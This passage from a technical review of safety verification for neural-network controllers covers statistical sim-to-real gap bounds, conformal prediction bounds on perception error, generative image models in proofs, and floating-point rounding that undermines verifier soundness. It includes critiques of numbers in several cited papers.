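Lützow and colleagues compared ConfID with two alternatives that hold back some runs to calibrate the final size of the sets. One fits the sets as ConfID does, and the other, the "residual box", draws a box around the prediction errors. On the quadrotor, ConfID covered at least 90 per cent of new runs in all 50 fits, but the alternatives fell below 90 per cent in up to 12 and 16 fits respectively. The residual box also gave trace-conformant sets 1.3 times as wide. The comparison is somewhat unfavourable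 to the alternatives, because they calibrated on only 12 runs. The team chose this as the smallest number with the same guaranteed average coverage as ConfID, but calibrating on more runs would have made the results less variable.

The robot data are the only measurements from hardware, and the guarantee for them is narrow. Each "run" is a half-second window cut at random from filtered recordings of 34 motions. New windows came from the same recordings, so the result is weak evidence about unrecorded motions. With 200 windows and seven scale factors, the 95 per cent confidence upper bound on the violation rate is about 6 per cent. At that rate, if windows were independent, 20 consecutive windows (10 seconds of motion) would all stay within the sets only 29 per cent of the time.

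Longer proofs also ran into a numerical problem. The model's friction term changes very steeply near zero speed, and for the simulation-conformant robot models the bounds on the linearisation error grew without limit over several steps. ConfID could fit these models, but no reachability tool could prove anything useful about them with such bounds. Lützow and colleagues call for tighter error bounds. Fitting the robot models took at most 11 seconds, so computing time was not a problem.

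### A single number for the gap

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, reduced the comparison between model and robot to one number. In each of N trials, they put the robot in a random state, gave it a random command and recorded how far its next state was from the model's prediction. The gap is the largest of these distances. Because it is the only number to fit, the bound (1 − ε)ᴺ applies directly.

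They tested this on a small wheeled robot in the Robotarium, a laboratory that other researchers can use remotely, and on a four-legged robot. They modelled both as a unicycle, a point that drives forward and turns. For the wheeled robot, 600 trials gave a gap of 0.198. By the formula, this gap covers at least 99.5 per cent of new trials with 95 per cent confidence, and a check against 2,400 trials agreed. For the four-legged robot, the gap from 100 trials covers at least 97 per cent of new trials.

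Akella and colleagues then tuned a controller for each robot in simulation, adding at each step a random disturbance no larger than the gap, until they could say with 95 per cent confidence that it would succeed in at least 99 per cent of random scenarios. On hardware, the wheeled robot reached its goal without a collision in all 40 test runs, and the four-legged robot in all 10. The same scenario bound gives 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 7 per cent for the wheeled robot, and the same confidence that it is below about 26 per cent for the four-legged robot.

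The gap would have been too large for a worst-case proof. It combines metres and radians, but if it were all position error, it would be 30 times the 6.6 millimetres that the wheeled robot can drive in one step. A disturbance of that size at every step could carry the robot across the 2-metre-wide arena in about ten steps, or a third of a second. The simulations avoid this by using random disturbances, which mostly cancel, but they therefore leave out steady errors, such as a wheel that always slips to the left.

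The 99.5 per cent applies to single steps, not whole runs, as does the figure for the taxiing aircraft's camera images. The longest runs in their simulations have 200 steps, and if the errors were independent, 63 per cent of runs that long would leave the bound at least once. ConfID's probability applies to all the steps of a run jointly, but its runs last only half a second.

### A gap that depends on the state and the command

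A single error bound has to be large enough for the worst state, even if the model is accurate almost everywhere. A simulation gap function γ(x, u) gives a separate bound for each state x and command u. A controller can then rely on the model where it is accurate and keep a larger margin where it is not. So far, researchers have computed such functions only between a simple model and a detailed simulator, because the method needs very many trials from chosen states.

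In *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) train a neural network to represent the gap between simulation and reality. The SCOTS tool automatically computes their symbolic controller, a table that assigns a command to each small cell of states. An earlier method from the same group used a fixed formula with adjustable weights, such as a polynomial, and could overestimate the gap badly if the formula had the wrong shape.

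Training makes the network's output at least as large as the measured gap at every point of a grid. To cover the points in between, Sangeerth and Jagtap add a margin that depends on the grid spacing and on how fast the gap and the network can change. In one example, a simulated robot can drive in any direction on a floor 3 metres square. The largest network outputs were 0.11 and 0.08 for its two coordinates. The printed constants give a margin of about 0.2, so most of the bound comes from the grid spacing rather than from differences measured in the simulator. The robot can travel 0.3 in one step, so the controller has little ability to correct for an error as large as the bound.

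The controller steered the simulated robot into an obstacle without the gap function and to its target with it. The paper shows one path for each case. The method assumes a deterministic simulator, in which the same state and command always lead to the same next state.

### Deriving the stochastic gap function

Many simulators include random sensor noise and actuator errors. In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) therefore compare the model's prediction f(x, u) with m(x, u), the average next state over many runs of the simulator.

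The derivation starts with sample points placed so that every state x lies within a distance ε of some sample point s. At each sample point, and for each command, they run the simulator repeatedly and take the mean. They then fit a formula q(x, u) that is at least as large as the measured difference from the model plus an allowance δ₁ for sampling error. For a state between sample points, the triangle inequality gives

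|m(x, u) − f(x, u)| ≤ |m(s, u) − f(s, u)| + |m(x, u) − m(s, u)| + |f(x, u) − f(s, u)|.

The first term on the right is at most q(s, u), provided that the sampling error is within δ₁. The other two compare nearby states. If L_m and L_f are Lipschitz constants of the simulator's measured mean and of the model, these terms are at most L_m ε + δ₂ and L_f ε, where δ₂ is another allowance for sampling error. Finally, q(s, u) is at most q(x, u) + L_q ε. Adding everything up gives the gap function

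γ(x, u) = q(x, u) + (L_m + L_f + L_q) ε + δ₂.

The probability comes from Chebyshev's inequality. If the variance of the simulator's next state is at most V, the mean of n runs differs from the true average by more than δ₁ with probability at most V/(n δ₁²). The corresponding bound for δ₂ is 2V/(n δ₂²).

Sangeerth and colleagues estimate two of the inputs, the Lipschitz constants and the variance, from data rather than deriving them by proof. A sharp change between sample points, such as a wheel catching on an edge, could exceed the estimated Lipschitz constants. For the variance, they use a value larger than their estimate for safety.

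### Forty-four collisions

The main example is a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the Gazebo simulator. It has to reach a target on a 4-metre-square floor without hitting obstacles. Sangeerth and colleagues first ran the robot 1,000 times from the same starting state, using a controller they had built on their earlier deterministic gap function. The robot collided in 44 runs. The earlier method treated the simulator as deterministic, so its bound did not cover random variation between runs.

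A controller built on the stochastic gap function had no collisions in 1,000 runs from that state, and the difference from the old controller is far too large to be chance. For this starting state, the new controller's collision rate is below 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. In a second example, the new method kept the average path of a simulated pendulum inside its limits, which the old method did not. It is less clear whether the improvement on the TurtleBot comes from the new guarantee, because the published numbers are inconsistent.

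The stated gap is about 0.112 metres per step in each direction, but each step lasts 0.01 seconds and the robot drives at up to 1 metre per second, so it can move at most 0.01 metres. If a disturbance can push the robot eleven times as far as it can drive, no controller can guarantee that it avoids the obstacles or even stays on the floor. The pendulum has the same problem. Its velocity can change by about 0.1 per step because of the gap, while the motor and gravity together can correct at most 0.03. No set of states inside the limits can then be invariant. The controllers worked in the simulator, but they cannot have been robust against the gap as printed. (The constants in the paper would actually give a smaller gap for the TurtleBot, about 0.022 metres, but that is still twice what the robot can drive.)

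The reported data collection time of 8.7 hours also seems too short. Covering all positions and headings with balls of the stated radius, 0.017, takes at least 4.9 million sample points. With 441 commands at each point and 1,000 repetitions of each command, that makes more than 2 trillion simulator steps, or about 70 million per second. Sangeerth and colleagues may have sampled only headings, since position makes no difference on a flat floor. About 185 headings would be enough, which would make the time plausible, but the paper does not mention this shortcut.

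### Does a bound on the average cover a single run?

The gap function limits only the average next state, so many runs can be unsafe even when the average is safe. Suppose the plant in the worked example follows x' = 0.5x + w, where w is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal probability. The average next state is 0.5x, as the undisturbed model predicts, so the gap is zero. But from x = 1, the next state is 1.3 half the time, which exceeds the limit of 1.2.

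Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this, and describe their guarantee as one for the expected trajectory, meaning the average path over all runs. But for a nonlinear system, the bound does not guarantee even that. Suppose the TurtleBot's heading is 60 degrees to the left in half the runs and 60 degrees to the right in the others. The model predicts full forward speed for the average heading, which is straight ahead, but the average forward speed of the actual runs is half that. Predicting the average path requires knowing how the states spread around it, which the gap function does not describe.

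A bound on single runs would have to cover both the average next state and the random variation around it. If the noise is bounded, engineers could add its bound to the one on the average and treat the total as an ordinary disturbance set. They could also fit the set to individual transitions, as ConfID does for simulation conformance.

### One point or all points at once

The stated guarantee for the TurtleBot is 95.95 per cent. It comes from adding the failure probabilities for its three state variables, each bounded using Chebyshev's inequality. But each bound applies to one state and one command chosen in advance. A controller relies on the gap function at thousands of states, and its proof is valid only if the bounds at all of them hold at once.

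Sangeerth and colleagues extend the result to all points by taking the largest of the individual probabilities. This shows that the bound is likely to hold at each point separately, which is weaker than showing that it is likely to hold at all points at once. The usual way to cover all points is to add their failure probabilities. At the stated 0.28 per cent per point, the sum for the 441 commands at a single state already exceeds 100 per cent, so this method gives no guarantee.

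Even the figure for one point is doubtful. With the printed variance of 0.007, an allowance of 0.01 and 1,000 repetitions, Chebyshev's inequality gives 7 per cent, not 0.28 per cent. Using all the printed values lowers the guarantee from 95.95 per cent to about 57 per cent. One of the inputs may be a misprint.

A better inequality could fix much of this. For noise without extreme outliers, the chance of a large error in the mean falls exponentially with the number of repetitions, so covering a thousand times as many points takes only moderately more repetitions at each point. Sangeerth and colleagues list such an analysis as future work. The scenario bound avoids the problem by making a single statement about a randomly drawn new run, but it does not give a guarantee that holds at every state.

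### From a table of commands to a neural network

The stochastic gap function covers only speeds and turn rates in steps of 0.1. This suits a symbolic controller, which selects commands from a finite list. A neural network can output any value in the range, such as 0.537, for which there are no data and no bound.

Engineers can address this in two ways. They can round the network's output to the nearest value on the list and verify the rounded controller, much as Bak and Tran rounded the aircraft's state before running their networks. Or they can add a margin for the distance to the nearest tested command, as Sangeerth and Jagtap do in their 2025 method, which covers a continuous range of commands but only for a deterministic simulator.

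A harder problem is that the probability bounds hold only for the conditions under which engineers collected the data. Akella and colleagues sampled states and commands at random, but a trained controller may spend much of its time in situations that random sampling rarely produces. If it meets some of them up to ten times as often as in the data, a violation rate of 1 per cent can rise to as much as 10 per cent. Retraining the network changes these frequencies again. Engineers can avoid the mismatch by collecting the data with the final controller in the loop, but then no proof covers the first runs on the real system.

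## Statistical bounds on perception error inside a proof

Engineers can fit a disturbance set to a vehicle's equations of motion because the equations predict the next state and measurement shows the prediction error. Cameras usually have no such equations. In the runway-taxiing task, the controller needs only two numbers, the aircraft's sideways position and its heading, but even an image reduced to 8 by 16 pixels contains 128. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) points out that a proof over images would first have to define every combination of pixels that looks like a runway. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) and *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) both report that there is no established way to model which images a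 real camera can produce. A proof that allows a small change to every pixel avoids this problem, but Katz and colleagues note that such changes do not include skid marks or different light.

Geometry predicts the length of each LiDAR ray, which seems to make LiDAR easier to model, but these predictions failed in the 2020 hallway trials when shiny walls deflected the rays.

### An error term in place of the sensor

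Many methods leave the sensor out of the proof and keep only its mistakes. They write the perception network's output y as the true quantity plus an error v:

x' = f(x, u), y = g(x) + v, u = h(y).

Here g(x) is the quantity that the network should estimate, such as a car's distance from the middle of its lane, and h is the controller. The lens, the weather and the network affect the loop only through v. The proof treats v as a disturbance and must hold for every v up to some bound b.

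In the worked example, where x' = 0.5x − 0.6v, the system stays safe forever if |v| never exceeds 1, as calculated earlier. Engineers would again need the missing model to prove that a real camera's error stays within that bound. Geng and colleagues instead compute the bound from the errors in past runs and accept a small probability that a new run will exceed it.

### How conformal prediction sets the bound

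Conformal prediction uses past errors to compute a bound that a new error will stay within with a chosen probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its uses for autonomous systems. Let α be the failure level, which is the probability the engineers will accept of a new error exceeding the bound. The procedure for perception error has four steps.

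1. Run the complete system N times, with the perception network and the controller in the loop, and record the true state by other means, such as extra position sensors.
2. Give each run a score, which is the largest |v| at any step of that run.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Use as the bound the score at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With 1,500 runs and α = 0.05, the formula gives 1,425.95, which rounds up to 1,426, so the bound is the 1,426th smallest score. If these runs and a new one are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, the new run's score is equally likely to take any of the 1,501 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it takes one of the lowest 1,426 places, and so lies within the bound, is 1,426/1,501, or just over 95 per cent.

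The argument requires no assumptions about the size or distribution of the errors. Independent runs under the same conditions are always exchangeable. In the worked example, the proof would succeed with a bound of 0.8 but not with a bound of 1.1, although both would be equally valid statistically.

The rank cannot be higher than the number of runs, so engineers need at least 1/α − 1 runs, which is 19 for a failure level of 5 per cent and 99 for 1 per cent. With the minimum number of runs, the bound is the largest error in any run. With fewer, the chance that the new run is the worst exceeds α, so engineers cannot derive a finite bound from the data.

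### One score for each run

Using the largest error in each run as one data point gives a bound that covers all steps of a run at once. The runs are exchangeable even if the steps within a run are not. A run of 90 steps produces 90 images, so 1,500 runs produce 135,000, but these images should not be treated as separate data points, because neighbouring images in a run resemble each other and are not exchangeable with images from other runs. The resulting bound would also apply to single images instead of whole runs, like the bounds for the taxiing aircraft.

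Another option is to compute a separate bound for each time step and add up the failure probabilities (a union bound). To keep the total at 5 per cent over 90 steps, each bound may fail with a probability of at most 0.056 per cent. That requires at least 1,799 runs, so 1,500 would not be enough to give any bound. The sum also tends to overstate the true failure probability, because a run with a badly blurred image at one step often has another at the next, and the union bound counts that run twice.

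With a single maximum, one difficult moment sets the bound for the entire run. In *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023), Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues multiply the error at each time step by a weight before taking the maximum, with small weights for steps where errors are usually large. Dividing the final bound by each step's weight gives a wide bound for the difficult steps and a narrow one for the rest. They choose the weights on one set of runs and compute the bound on another, because the first set fits the weights better than a new run would and is therefore no longer exchangeable with it.

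### From a bounded error to a safe run

The guarantee for the whole system combines the proof with the bound. The proof shows that a run is safe if |v| stays within b at every step. An unsafe run must therefore contain at least one step where |v| exceeds b, which gives

P(run is unsafe) ≤ P(|v| > b at some step) ≤ α.

The probability does not grow with the number of steps, since the bound covers the whole run. If engineers also estimate the disturbance set for the equations of motion from data, with a failure probability of β per run, the total failure probability is at most α + β. The true rate of unsafe runs can be much lower than α, because an error that exceeds the bound doesn't always make the run unsafe. In the worked example, an error of 1.5 at x = 0 moves the state only to −0.9.

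Lindemann and colleagues simulate a robot that has to pass within 0.6 of two places, whose positions it knows only from noisy sensors. The score is the larger of the two sensor errors, and C is the bound on that score. The robot plans a path that passes within 0.6 − C of each measured position, so it passes within 0.6 of the true one whenever the bound holds. Over 500 repetitions of the calibration at each sample size, the bound held for 96.3 per cent of new readings with 100 calibration samples, 94.7 per cent with 500 and 95.7 per cent with 1,000. These rates are as close to 95 per cent as one could expect from that many repetitions.

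The proof covers every combination of starting state and errors within the bound, including combinations that never came up in the calibration runs. Engineers can also recheck its reachable sets against a different unsafe set. Counting safe runs of the complete system does not measure how much error the loop tolerates, but it can give a tighter bound on the failure rate. If all 1,500 runs were safe, the scenario bound from the previous section would give 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.2 per cent of future runs are unsafe, compared with 5 per cent from the combined guarantee. When runs are scarce, the proof can make a measurable difference, as the results for image-based controllers below show.

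### Bounds that change with the state

Perception errors often depend on the system's state. Images blur at high speed, and LiDAR readings are harder to interpret near a corner. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the state space into regions and compute a bound on the error in each.

Suppose that in the worked example the error can reach 1.4 when |x| is at most 0.6, but only 0.9 when |x| is larger. A single bound would have to be 1.4, which would allow the next state to be up to 0.6 + 0.84 = 1.44 from zero, past the limit of 1.2. With a separate bound for each region, the next state is at most 0.3 + 0.84 = 1.14 from zero if the system starts in the inner region, and at most 0.6 + 0.54 = 1.14 if it starts in the outer one. Both are within the limit, so the proof succeeds for the same sensor. A bound that changes only with time would not help, because the system could be in either region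 at any step.

For each region, the score of a run is its largest error while it is inside that region. Each region i has its own failure level αᵢ, and these add up to α, so the combined guarantee still holds. This is a union bound too, but over a handful of regions instead of 90 time steps. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the method, gives all regions the same level. The later version can use a higher failure level in a region with a few extreme errors, which lowers the bound there, and compensate with lower levels in regions where doing so raises the bound only slightly.

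Splitting into more regions helps only if errors differ enough between regions to outweigh having to use a higher-ranked score as each bound. With 1,500 runs and a single region, the bound is the 75th largest score. With seven regions, equal levels and every run visiting every region, each bound is the tenth largest score in its region.

Geng and colleagues choose the regions with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection.

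1. Generate 1,000 random candidates, each a set of straight cuts through the state space that divides it into boxes, with equal failure levels.
2. Compute the error bounds for each candidate and add them up over all recorded states. Frequently visited regions and early time steps count for more, because errors there do the most to enlarge later reachable sets.
3. Keep the better half of the candidates. Replace the others by combining pairs of survivors and randomly changing some of their cuts and failure levels.
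4. After 100 rounds, take the best candidate and compute its final bounds on runs that the search did not use.

The last step keeps the bounds valid even when a poor search makes them loose, because the calibration runs were not used to choose the regions.

When a box contains no recorded states, the method merges it with the neighbouring region that has the lowest bound. This is compatible with the probability guarantee because runs seldom enter such boxes, but if a run does enter one, the bound there is little more than a guess.

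### Merging branches

State-dependent bounds make the reachability analysis slower. When a reachable set crosses a boundary between regions, the tool must split it and follow each part with a different error bound. The parts can split again at the next step, so their number can grow exponentially.

Geng and colleagues limit this growth by merging branches once their number exceeds a chosen maximum. Their algorithm groups branches whose midpoints are close together, averages the Taylor models in each group, and widens the remainder until the result contains them all. For plain intervals, merging [0.2, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.7] would give [0.2, 0.7]. If the remainder becomes too wide, the tool converts it into a named unknown, for the same reason as in the first worked example. Merging is sound because the new set contains all the old ones, but it adds surplus.

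### Two simulated tests

The first test is Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a car with a weak engine must swing back and forth in a valley to get up a hill. A perception network estimates the car's position from images of 400 by 600 pixels, and a small neural network sets the thrust. Geng and colleagues trained the perception network on images with different levels of contrast, then added blur, which the training images did not have. They simulated 4,000 runs of 90 steps, used 500 to choose the regions and 1,500 to compute the bounds, and kept 2,000 for testing.

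The second test is a model of the one-tenth-scale racing car taking a corner. A perception network uses 21 LiDAR rays to estimate the car's heading and distance relative to a reference path, and a particle filter smooths these estimates by tracking 2,000 possible positions of the car. A conventional controller then steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the combined error. The 4,000 runs, each lasting 5 seconds, were also generated rather than recorded on the physical car. Of these, 1,000 were used for choosing regions and 1,000 for the bounds.

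Both tests use the time-based method of Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues as the baseline, and all guarantees are for 95 per cent of runs. Set size is the sum of the widths of the reachable sets over all steps for Mountain Car, and their total area for the racing car. The last column shows how many of the 2,000 test runs stayed within the error bounds.

| Test and method | Set size | Hours | Test runs within bounds |
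|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, 2 regions, unequal levels | 9.50 | 96 | 95.2% |
| Mountain Car, 4 regions, unequal levels | 5.25 | 111 | 95.2% |
| Mountain Car, 7 regions, equal levels | 4.36 | 256 | 95.2% |
| Mountain Car, best time-based result | 5.51 | 48 | 94.2% |
| Racing car, 9 regions, unequal levels | 2.456 m² | 213 | 97.5% |
| Racing car, best time-based result | 2.469 m² | 196 | 94.6% |

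On Mountain Car, seven regions made the sets 21 per cent smaller than the best baseline but took more than five times as long. Two regions made them much larger than the baseline. Allowing unequal failure levels hardly mattered with seven regions, where the set size was 4.362 instead of 4.360. Geng and colleagues did not give the time-based method the same computing time, for example by splitting its starting range more finely, so some of the difference may come from extra computation. (The paper states that the proof used 200 starting pieces of width 0.0001. These would cover only a fifth of the starting range, so one of the numbers is probably a misprint.)

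On the racing car, the difference in area is half a per cent, too small to matter. The distance from the walls is what counts for safety, and the state-dependent bounds did slightly better on it. They guarantee about 21 cm, compared with about 20 cm for the time-based bounds. Both figures are below the 30 cm margin in the 2020 proofs, though those proofs were for a different controller. The region bounds also held for more runs than necessary, so they could be somewhat tighter. This is probably because the union bound adds the failure levels of nine regions as if no run could exceed two bounds at once.

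Most of the branching in the racing-car proof came from the controller, which switches between full left and full right whenever the error estimate could have either sign. Merging branches to keep their number under a limit made the proof manageable. With a limit of 25 branches per step, the proof took 49 hours and guaranteed that the car stays at least 9 cm from the wall. A limit of 100 took 109 hours and raised the guaranteed distance to 21 cm. A limit of 500 took 336 hours and did not improve the distance, because the car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before most of the branches appear.

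The test runs confirm that the bounds cover roughly the stated share of runs when calibration and testing use the same simulator. In Mountain Car, the perception network was not trained on blurred images, but they were used in calibration. The result therefore shows that conformal prediction gives valid bounds for a network working outside its training conditions, but not what happens if conditions change after calibration. The description of the racing-car data does not mention reflected rays, so those simulations provide no evidence about the fault that caused most of the trouble on the real car.

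### Small networks in place of an image-based controller

The error-term approach requires a separate perception network whose output engineers can compare with the true value. Some controllers have no such output because a single network turns the image directly into a command. For these controllers, *Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) trains small networks that take the true state as input and imitate the image-based controller. It verifies the small networks with POLAR, then enlarges the reachable sets to account for imitation error.

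Training a small network means balancing a close match to the original against keeping its output from changing sharply with its input, since sharp changes make the reachable sets grow. One small network rarely matches the original well everywhere, so the method splits the starting set and trains several.

Conformal prediction then bounds the difference between the original controller and its imitation, using either trajectories or actions. The trajectory-based version runs both controllers from the same start, records the greatest distance between their paths, and adds the resulting bound once to each finished reachable set. The action-based version records the greatest difference between the two controllers' commands at the same moment and adds the resulting bound to the range of commands at every step of the analysis.

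The action-based version is usually more pessimistic. Suppose an image-based controller for the worked example differs from the command −0.6x by up to 0.1. The action-based analysis must allow for the difference always having the same sign, which can increase the radius by as much as 0.2 over time. If the difference actually alternates in sign, the two controllers' paths stay within 0.1 of each other, and the trajectory-based version adds only 0.1 to the radius.

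Geng, Baldauf and colleagues tested both versions on simulated pendulum, Mountain Car and cart-pole problems, with 60 runs for each region of starting states. The system had to be in a goal set at the end of the run. They treated a small cell of starting states as truly safe if ten simulations from it all reached the goal. The table shows the share of these safe cells that each version verified, and the share that a purely statistical method verified using the same runs.

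| Problem | Statistics only | Trajectory-based, several networks | Action-based, several networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 65.6% | 79.4% | 40.5% |
| Mountain Car | 46.9% | 72.1% | 26.6% |
| Cart-pole | 67.0% | 74.5% | 72.4% |

The trajectory-based version, which combines a proof with statistics, did better than statistics alone on all three problems, but the action-based version did worse than statistics alone on two of them. Using several small networks mattered most for the action-based version, which verified only 6 per cent of the safe cells on the pendulum with a single network. At least 97.9 per cent of the "safe" verdicts from the multi-network methods were correct, above the required 95 per cent.

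The method assumes that each state always produces the same image. One experiment tested this assumption by adding random noise to the state before generating the image. With the trajectory-based version, the share of verified pendulum cells fell to 67 per cent with weak noise and 53 per cent with stronger noise, while nearly all "safe" verdicts remained correct. This noise shifts the viewpoint slightly, so the experiment does not cover rain, glare or an object in front of the camera.

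The paper's theorems are stronger than conformal prediction justifies. According to them, the enlarged sets contain every trajectory of the image-based system with 95 per cent probability. Conformal prediction only guarantees that the sets contain the trajectory from a randomly chosen start with at least that probability. With 60 runs, the bound is the third largest recorded difference, so two of the runs normally exceed it.

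The published training algorithm also slightly weakens the statistical guarantee. It retrains a network when the computed bound is too large and keeps it when the bound is small, so it tends to keep networks whose 60 runs happened to produce small errors. Computing the final bounds on fresh runs would solve this.

### Generating the images

The main alternative keeps images in the proof but replaces the camera with a generative model, a network that produces artificial images. For the taxiing aircraft, Katz and colleagues used a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones.

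The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two extra numbers for details that the state leaves out, such as how much of a centreline dash is visible. Its output feeds into the perception network, so the two form a single network with four inputs instead of 128. The verifier can then cover every value of the extra numbers by treating them as disturbances.

Katz and colleagues split the positions and headings into 16,384 cells and computed the range of steering commands for each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts anywhere across the runway's width with a reasonably small heading error. If the initial heading error is below 10 degrees, the aircraft also reaches a region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. These results are not probabilistic, but they apply only to images that the generator can produce.

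The group trained the generator on 10,000 images of a 200-metre stretch of one runway in a flight simulator. To check how well it covered them, the group searched for the closest generated image to each training image. This test exposed a faulty generator that produced only views between the painted dashes, a common failure called mode collapse. The better generator came close to most training images but rarely matched one exactly, so strictly speaking the proof does not apply even to the training images. The search used no new images and did not test other weather or times of day, which the group left to future work.

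The group also restricted the extra numbers to the range from −0.8 to 0.8, because the generator produced unrealistic images near the ends of the original range from −1 to 1. This may well be reasonable, but the choice of generator settings determines which images the proof covers.

Scale is a further obstacle. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* reports that the earlier approach could not prove any state safe on the emergency-braking problem, which has 24 times as many image values as the baseline's task. Joining several control steps into one network, as described earlier, made some proofs possible.

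An error bound computed from real runs does not need realistic artificial images, but it requires the true state for every recorded image. Verification can cover every setting of an image generator's inputs, including rare combinations, but the proof does not establish how often a real camera produces similar images. Geng, Baldauf and colleagues criticise generative models for this missing link with reality, but their own tests also use simulated images, so those tests do not show how well their method works with a real camera.

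### What the 95 per cent refers to

The probability in the combined guarantee is an average over runs with random starting states, so it may not hold from every start. The racing car starts in a box 20 cm wide and 1 m long. If all positions are equally likely, a 95 per cent guarantee would still allow a crash on every run that begins in one strip 1 cm wide running the length of the box. The guarantee also covers only a single run, since each new run brings another chance of exceeding the bound.

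Lower failure levels need much more data. For a failure level of one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 calibration runs. At 5 seconds each, these would take 58 days of continuous driving, and the bound would be the largest error in that time.

The 95 per cent is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. Lindemann and colleagues explain that the true share of new runs within the bound varies from set to set, following a beta distribution. With 1,500 runs, the share almost always lies between 93 and 97 per cent. With 60 runs, as in the tests of image-based controllers, about one calibration in twenty gives a bound that covers less than 90 per cent of new runs. Engineers can use a higher rank to be 95 per cent confident that the bound covers at least 95 per cent of new runs. One formula in the survey raises the rank from 1,426 to 1,474 out of 1,500.

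All these figures depend on the assumption that new runs are exchangeable with the calibration runs. A change of controller breaks this assumption, as it does for fitted disturbance sets. In the worked example, the controller halves the state at every step, so the state soon gets close to zero. With the weaker command u = −0.2x, the state shrinks by only 10 per cent a step and stays far from zero for much longer. If the camera is less accurate there, the old bound is too small. Separate bounds for each region reduce the problem but do not remove it, since a longer stay in a region gives more chances for a large error. Waite, Geng and colleagues therefore require calibration runs with the intended controller and leave other cases to future work.

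Weather can change while the system stays the same. Suppose all calibration runs took place in dry conditions and one run in ten now takes place in rain. If the error exceeds the bound in every rainy run, the overall failure probability rises from 5 to 14.5 per cent, and on a rainy day it is 100 per cent. Corrections exist for changes of limited size, but engineers need to know or assume how large the change is.

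A guarantee for a new site is harder still, because all runs in one hallway share the same walls, lighting and reflections. A thousand runs in that hallway are exchangeable with the next run there, but they sample only one hallway. Engineers who wanted a guarantee for an unfamiliar hallway would have to sample hallways at random and give each a single score, such as the largest error over a fixed number of runs. A failure level of 5 per cent would then require at least 19 hallways, however many runs the car makes in each.

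## Rounding error and the deployed program

The proofs described so far assume exact arithmetic, but the processor that runs the network rounds after almost every operation. The deployed controller therefore differs slightly from the one in the proof, even when the models of the plant and the sensor are perfect.

### Why one network can give several outputs

Most machine-learning software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers by default, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) note in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*. This format is a binary version of scientific notation with 24 significant binary digits (about seven decimal digits), compared with 53 in the 64-bit format. Each 32-bit operation rounds its result to the nearest number in the format, which normally changes the result by at most 6 parts in 100 million (2⁻²⁴).

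The order of operations also affects the result, as an example from Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, shows with three numbers. Just above 2⁵³, neighbouring 64-bit numbers are two apart, so 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³. Working from left to right therefore gives

2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ = 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 = 1.

Precision has a similar effect: 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in the 32-bit format and 1 in the 64-bit format.

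A neuron may add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking the results of neural-network computations, lists scheduling as another source of variation. The order of addition affects the rounding, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input.

Rounding can break even properties that look obvious. The softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), rises with x in exact arithmetic. Manino and colleagues found that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

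In the worked example, the nearest 32-bit number to the weight 0.6 is about 0.600000024. For any |x| up to 1.2, rounding the measured state, the weight and their product changes the command −0.6x by less than 0.0000001 in total. The closed loop tolerates a push of 0.6, which is more than six million times as large.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's output in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program can produce.

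Careful rounding inside the verifier achieves only theoretical soundness. Suppose a verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and evaluates the sum above in the order 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1. No step needs rounding, so both bounds equal the exact answer, 1. A program that first adds 1 to 2⁵³ outputs 0, which is outside the bounds.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed earlier, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, that rounding can invalidate verification results. They tested an image-classifier verifier based on real arithmetic and found pairs of nearly identical images that it wrongly guaranteed would get the same label. They also compared five standard ways of computing the same type of network layer and found that the rounding errors usually differed.

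Szász and colleagues tested eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) in ten configurations of precision and hardware. They ran the tests on image classifiers they had manipulated to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. Such a classifier could label 98 per cent of test images correctly in one computing environment and 0.1 per cent in another.

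All ten configurations detected the easiest of the four manipulations. Four also detected a harder one, which the team attributes to luck. None detected the other two, so none of the verifiers is practically sound. One of those two never took effect in the eight environments the team tried, but a verifier cannot justifiably rule it out without information about the order of operations.

Verification is easier if the deployed program always uses the same precision, rounding and order of operations. Interval bounds are then practically sound, provided that the verifier follows the same steps. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result. Szász and colleagues suspect that this is computationally intractable in general, and they prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always work.

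### Ordinary networks

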